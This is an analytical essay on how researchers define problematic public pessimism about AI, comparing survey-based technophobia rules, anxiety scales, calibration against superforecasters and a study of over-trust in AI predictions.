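However, pessimism is a poor measure of resistance to AI. Among daily users, 31% expected AI to make society worse. Since 80% of daily users trusted its information, at least 11% must have held both views (80 + 31 − 100). Use also grew while pessimism was widespread. The share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, when 54% of all adults expected it to make society worse.

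Even if distrust did keep people from using AI, that would be a problem only if they were missing something worthwhile. A patient who refuses a diagnostic tool is worse off if the tool is accurate but better off if it is unreliable. Whether people trust a system too little depends on how reliable it is, which a survey of attitudes does not measure.

### How to make a technophobe

In *“You’re fired,” says the robot*, McClure (2018) found a "sizable population" of technophobes among 1,541 American adults in Chapman University's national survey of fears. He later told Mills, in an interview in *Should We Fear Robots?*, that he counted anyone who was "afraid" or "very afraid" of at least one of five things as a technophobe. By that definition, 37% of respondents were technophobes.

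Chapman University published the answers to each item:

| How afraid are you of... | Afraid | Very afraid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots replacing people in the workforce | 16.9% | 12.0% | 28.9% |
| People trusting AI to do work | 15.2% | 10.6% | 25.8% |
| Robots that make their own decisions and take their own actions | 14.2% | 9.7% | 23.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | 12.9% | 9.3% | 22.2% |
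| Technology that you don't understand | 12.4% | 6.6% | 19.0% |

The totals add up to about 120, so every 100 respondents reported about 120 fears. Only 37 of those 100 were technophobes, so technophobes had an average of about 3.2 of the five fears. Most of the people McClure's rule classed as technophobes therefore had more than one fear.

The published tables don't show which respondents gave which answers, so the share under most other rules can only be given as a range. For example, a rule might require two fears. Counting one fear for each of the 37 technophobes leaves about 83 fears, and each person can have at most four of these. At least 21 of the 37 (83 ÷ 4, rounded up) must therefore have had two or more fears.

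| Rule | Technophobes |
|---|---|
| At least slightly afraid of any item | 61% or more |
| Afraid or very afraid of any item (McClure's rule) | 37% |
| Afraid or very afraid of two or more items | 21–37% |
| Very afraid of any item | 12–37% |
| Afraid or very afraid of all five items | 19% or less |
| Very afraid of all five items | 6.6% or less |

McClure's rule also gives odd results for other fears. In the same survey, 37% of Americans were afraid or very afraid of not having enough money for the future, and 44% of a terrorist attack. The rule would class the first group as having a phobia about money, which few people would accept.

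*People Afraid of Robots* (2017), a press release from McClure's university, Baylor, stated that more people feared such technology than romantic rejection or police brutality. The release compared a group of five fears with individual ones, but the conclusion also holds for artificial intelligence alone, which 22% feared, compared with 15% for police brutality and 10% for romantic rejection.

Chapman University's *Survey of American Fears Methods Report 2025* (2025) shows that 49% of 1,015 U.S. adults were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce, so at least that many would count as technophobes under the rule. The earlier item was about robots, so some of the increase may be due to the new wording.

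### Is there a clinical cut-off?

A psychiatrist would not diagnose a phobia from one such answer. The diagnosis requires a fear that is out of proportion to the danger, lasts for months, and causes serious distress or disrupts a person's life. McClure's items measure only how afraid people are.

The 21-item AI Anxiety Scale was not built for diagnosis either. *Clinical learning experiences and artificial intelligence–related anxiety among midwifery students* describes it as designed solely to assess people's opinions and emotional responses. A cut-off from one version would not work for another. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* used seven answer options, giving totals of 21 to 147, while *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* used five, giving totals of 21 to 105. A total of 84, an average of 4 per item, is the neutral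 midpoint on the seven-point version but only one step below the strongest answer on the five-point version.

Both papers treat a higher total score as a sign of more anxiety, and neither names a clinical threshold in its description of the scale. To validate a threshold, researchers would have to interview people who had taken the questionnaire, diagnose any anxiety disorders, and find the score that best separated people with a disorder from those without one.

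Even a fairly good cut-off can mislead if the disorder is rare. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have a disorder, and a cut-off correctly flags 40 of them but also flags 190 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 230 people above the cut-off, or 17%, would have the disorder. A newspaper that reported a 23% rate of "AI anxiety disorder" would be overstating the true rate, 5%, nearly fivefold.

### Too calm and too alarmed

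A person is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Nobody can check this yet for most AI dangers, so researchers compare the public's estimates with those of people who have good forecasting records.

By that standard, the public underestimates the risk of a major AI harm event and overestimates the risk of extinction. LEAP's public respondents gave a major AI harm event by 2050 a 35% chance, half the superforecasters' 70%. In the XPT's public survey, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 2%, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. A campaign to reassure people might make their extinction estimate more accurate by that standard but their estimate of a major harm event less accurate.

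Whether the public appears more pessimistic than superforecasters about extinction also depends on the answer format. When the public answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events, its median estimate was 1 in 30 million, far below the superforecasters' figure rather than above it.

The benchmark may be wrong too. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that experts in a subject often forecast it poorly, and in the XPT, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than experts did. Someone who correctly expected faster progress would have looked miscalibrated compared with either group.

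### When worry harms the person who has it

A belief about AI can be accurate and still distress the person who holds it, or absurd and cause no distress. If pessimism is classed as a problem because worry harms the worrier, it does not matter whether the worry is accurate.

Chapman University's *What are Americans really afraid of?* links persistent fear to poor decisions, anxiety, depression and bad physical health. McClure found that technophobes were more likely than other people to feel nervous, sleep badly or be unable to stop worrying. They were also two to three times as likely to fear unemployment and financial insecurity.

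Fear of technology may not have caused these symptoms. Anxious people may be more afraid of most things, including technology, though McClure told Baylor University that technophobes are "not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". An insecure job could cause both the poor sleep and the fear of robots, in which case a secure job would help more than reassurance about AI.

Most technophobes also seem to have been coping. Only 12.6% of all respondents had been unable to stop or control their worrying on more than half of the previous 14 days, whatever they were worrying about. Even if all of them were technophobes, they would be only about a third of the technophobes (12.6 ÷ 37). A survey could measure the harm directly by asking whether worry about AI had kept people awake or stopped them from working.

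### When the risk is the problem

McClure told Mills that he "wouldn't say technophobes are being irrational at all", given how many manufacturing jobs automation and outsourcing had already taken. On this view, trying to cure people of their worry removes a warning without reducing the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues similarly want policymakers and researchers to reduce the risks that already concern the public.

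People who complain about pessimism can take some worries seriously and dismiss others. ITIF, the think tank that attacked Blue Rose Research's poll, agrees that concerns about losing jobs to technology deserve serious attention, and it blames governments for doing a poor job of helping displaced workers. But it dismisses the poll's question about AI smarter than humans as a "science-fiction hypothetical".

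People often cite past alarms over new technology to argue that pessimism about AI is unfounded. Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) cites the 1980s, when some people found the personal computer so terrifying that "computerphobia" became a word, and notes that people once wondered whether telephones could reach the dead. These cases show that new technology can attract unfounded fears, but they are weak evidence about AI because other fears of new machines were well founded. In the 19th century, for example, English textile workers destroyed machines that let employers replace them with cheaper, less skilled labour.

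The rival view also has a weakness. If any amount of worry counts as sound so long as some risk exists, no survey result could count against the view. Its supporters need to say how large they think the risk is and how much worry would be too much. Anxiety about AI may also have positive effects on some people and worsen the behaviour of others, according to *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*.

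### Too much faith in AI

Optimists can be ignorant or miscalibrated too, and their trust can cost them money. Naito and Shirado (2026) tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were already fixed when participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone.

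In the first two of Naito and Shirado's four experiments, about 43% of people who heard that an AI had made a prediction took only Box B. When people thought a random device had set the box's contents, 26% took only Box B in the first experiment and 15% did in the second. The AI therefore seems to have changed the choices of between 15% and 30% of people. Naito and Shirado overstate its effect when they describe more than 40% of participants as treating AI as an authority on their own behaviour.

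A person who took one box gave up $1 of a possible $4 if Box B was full, and the only $1 available if it was empty. Because 43% of people took one box, average earnings fell by between 11% and 43%.

Naito and Shirado do not call this irrational. Someone who treats her own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted may expect Box B to be full if she takes only that box. But this reasoning pays only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time, and participants estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average. At that accuracy, the expected payoffs are:

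- Box B alone: 0.62 × $3 = $1.86
- Both boxes: $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14

So even on that reasoning, a person with the average belief should have taken both boxes.

The people who took one box tended to know more about AI, so teaching people about AI would not necessarily correct this kind of over-trust. People's feelings about AI made no difference to their choice, so the study is evidence about deference to AI and not about optimism. People also deferred to human experts. In a third experiment with everyday scenarios, 37% made the equivalent choice when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

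AI researchers also worry about over-trust. In the UCL survey, 3.3% named overuse of AI as their greatest worry and 3.0% named uncritical use, compared with 3.4% for existential risk. Another 5.4% named the public's poor understanding of AI, but the sample answer for that category is about people who think too highly of current AI and fail to see that it "is not intelligent".

Optimists get gentler labels, however. A definition that makes someone a technophobe for one strong fear should, to be consistent, make someone a "technomaniac" for one strong hope. In Anthropic's survey of Americans, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, but nobody classes that hope as a problem.

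### One respondent, six verdicts

Suppose Ruth uses AI every day and expects it to destroy many jobs. She is "afraid" of this but not "very afraid", sleeps well, and puts the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 1%.

| Definition | Illustrative rule | Is Ruth's pessimism a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Her estimate is above the XPT experts' 3% | No |
| Obstacle to adoption | She avoids AI | No |
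| Phobia | She is afraid of at least one of McClure's five items | Yes |
| Miscalibration | Her estimate is above the superforecasters' 0.38% | Yes |
| Harm to the holder | Worry about AI disrupts her sleep or work | No |
| Sound response | Her worry is out of proportion to the risk | Not if AI will destroy many jobs |

Some disputes about Ruth are factual. Researchers can find out whether more information would change her mind and whether her worry keeps her awake, and they can wait to see whether the jobs disappear. The dispute over her 1% is also factual, but nobody would be alive to check the forecasts if the worst happened.

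Other disputes are about values. Two people can agree that distrust slows the spread of AI but disagree about whether that is bad. They can also both accept Ruth's 1% but disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to take such a risk. Deciding when fear becomes a disorder involves both facts and values. Researchers can measure how much a fear disrupts someone's life, but how much disruption is too much is a value judgment.

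McClure devised his definition for data that Chapman University had already collected. Nothing suggests that he chose it to get a high figure, but readers can't rule that out for any rule that researchers write after seeing the answers. Researchers who plan to class pessimism as a problem should therefore decide several things in advance:

- The cut-off, including how many fears a person must have and how strong they must be.
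- The benchmark. Ruth's 1% is too low compared with the experts and too high compared with the superforecasters, so choosing between them afterwards would mean choosing the result.
- The answer format, which should be the same for the public and for the benchmark group.
- The evidence of harm, such as a set number of nights of lost sleep that respondents themselves blame on AI.
- The treatment of optimists. A study that counts people whose estimates of danger are too high should also count those whose estimates are too low.
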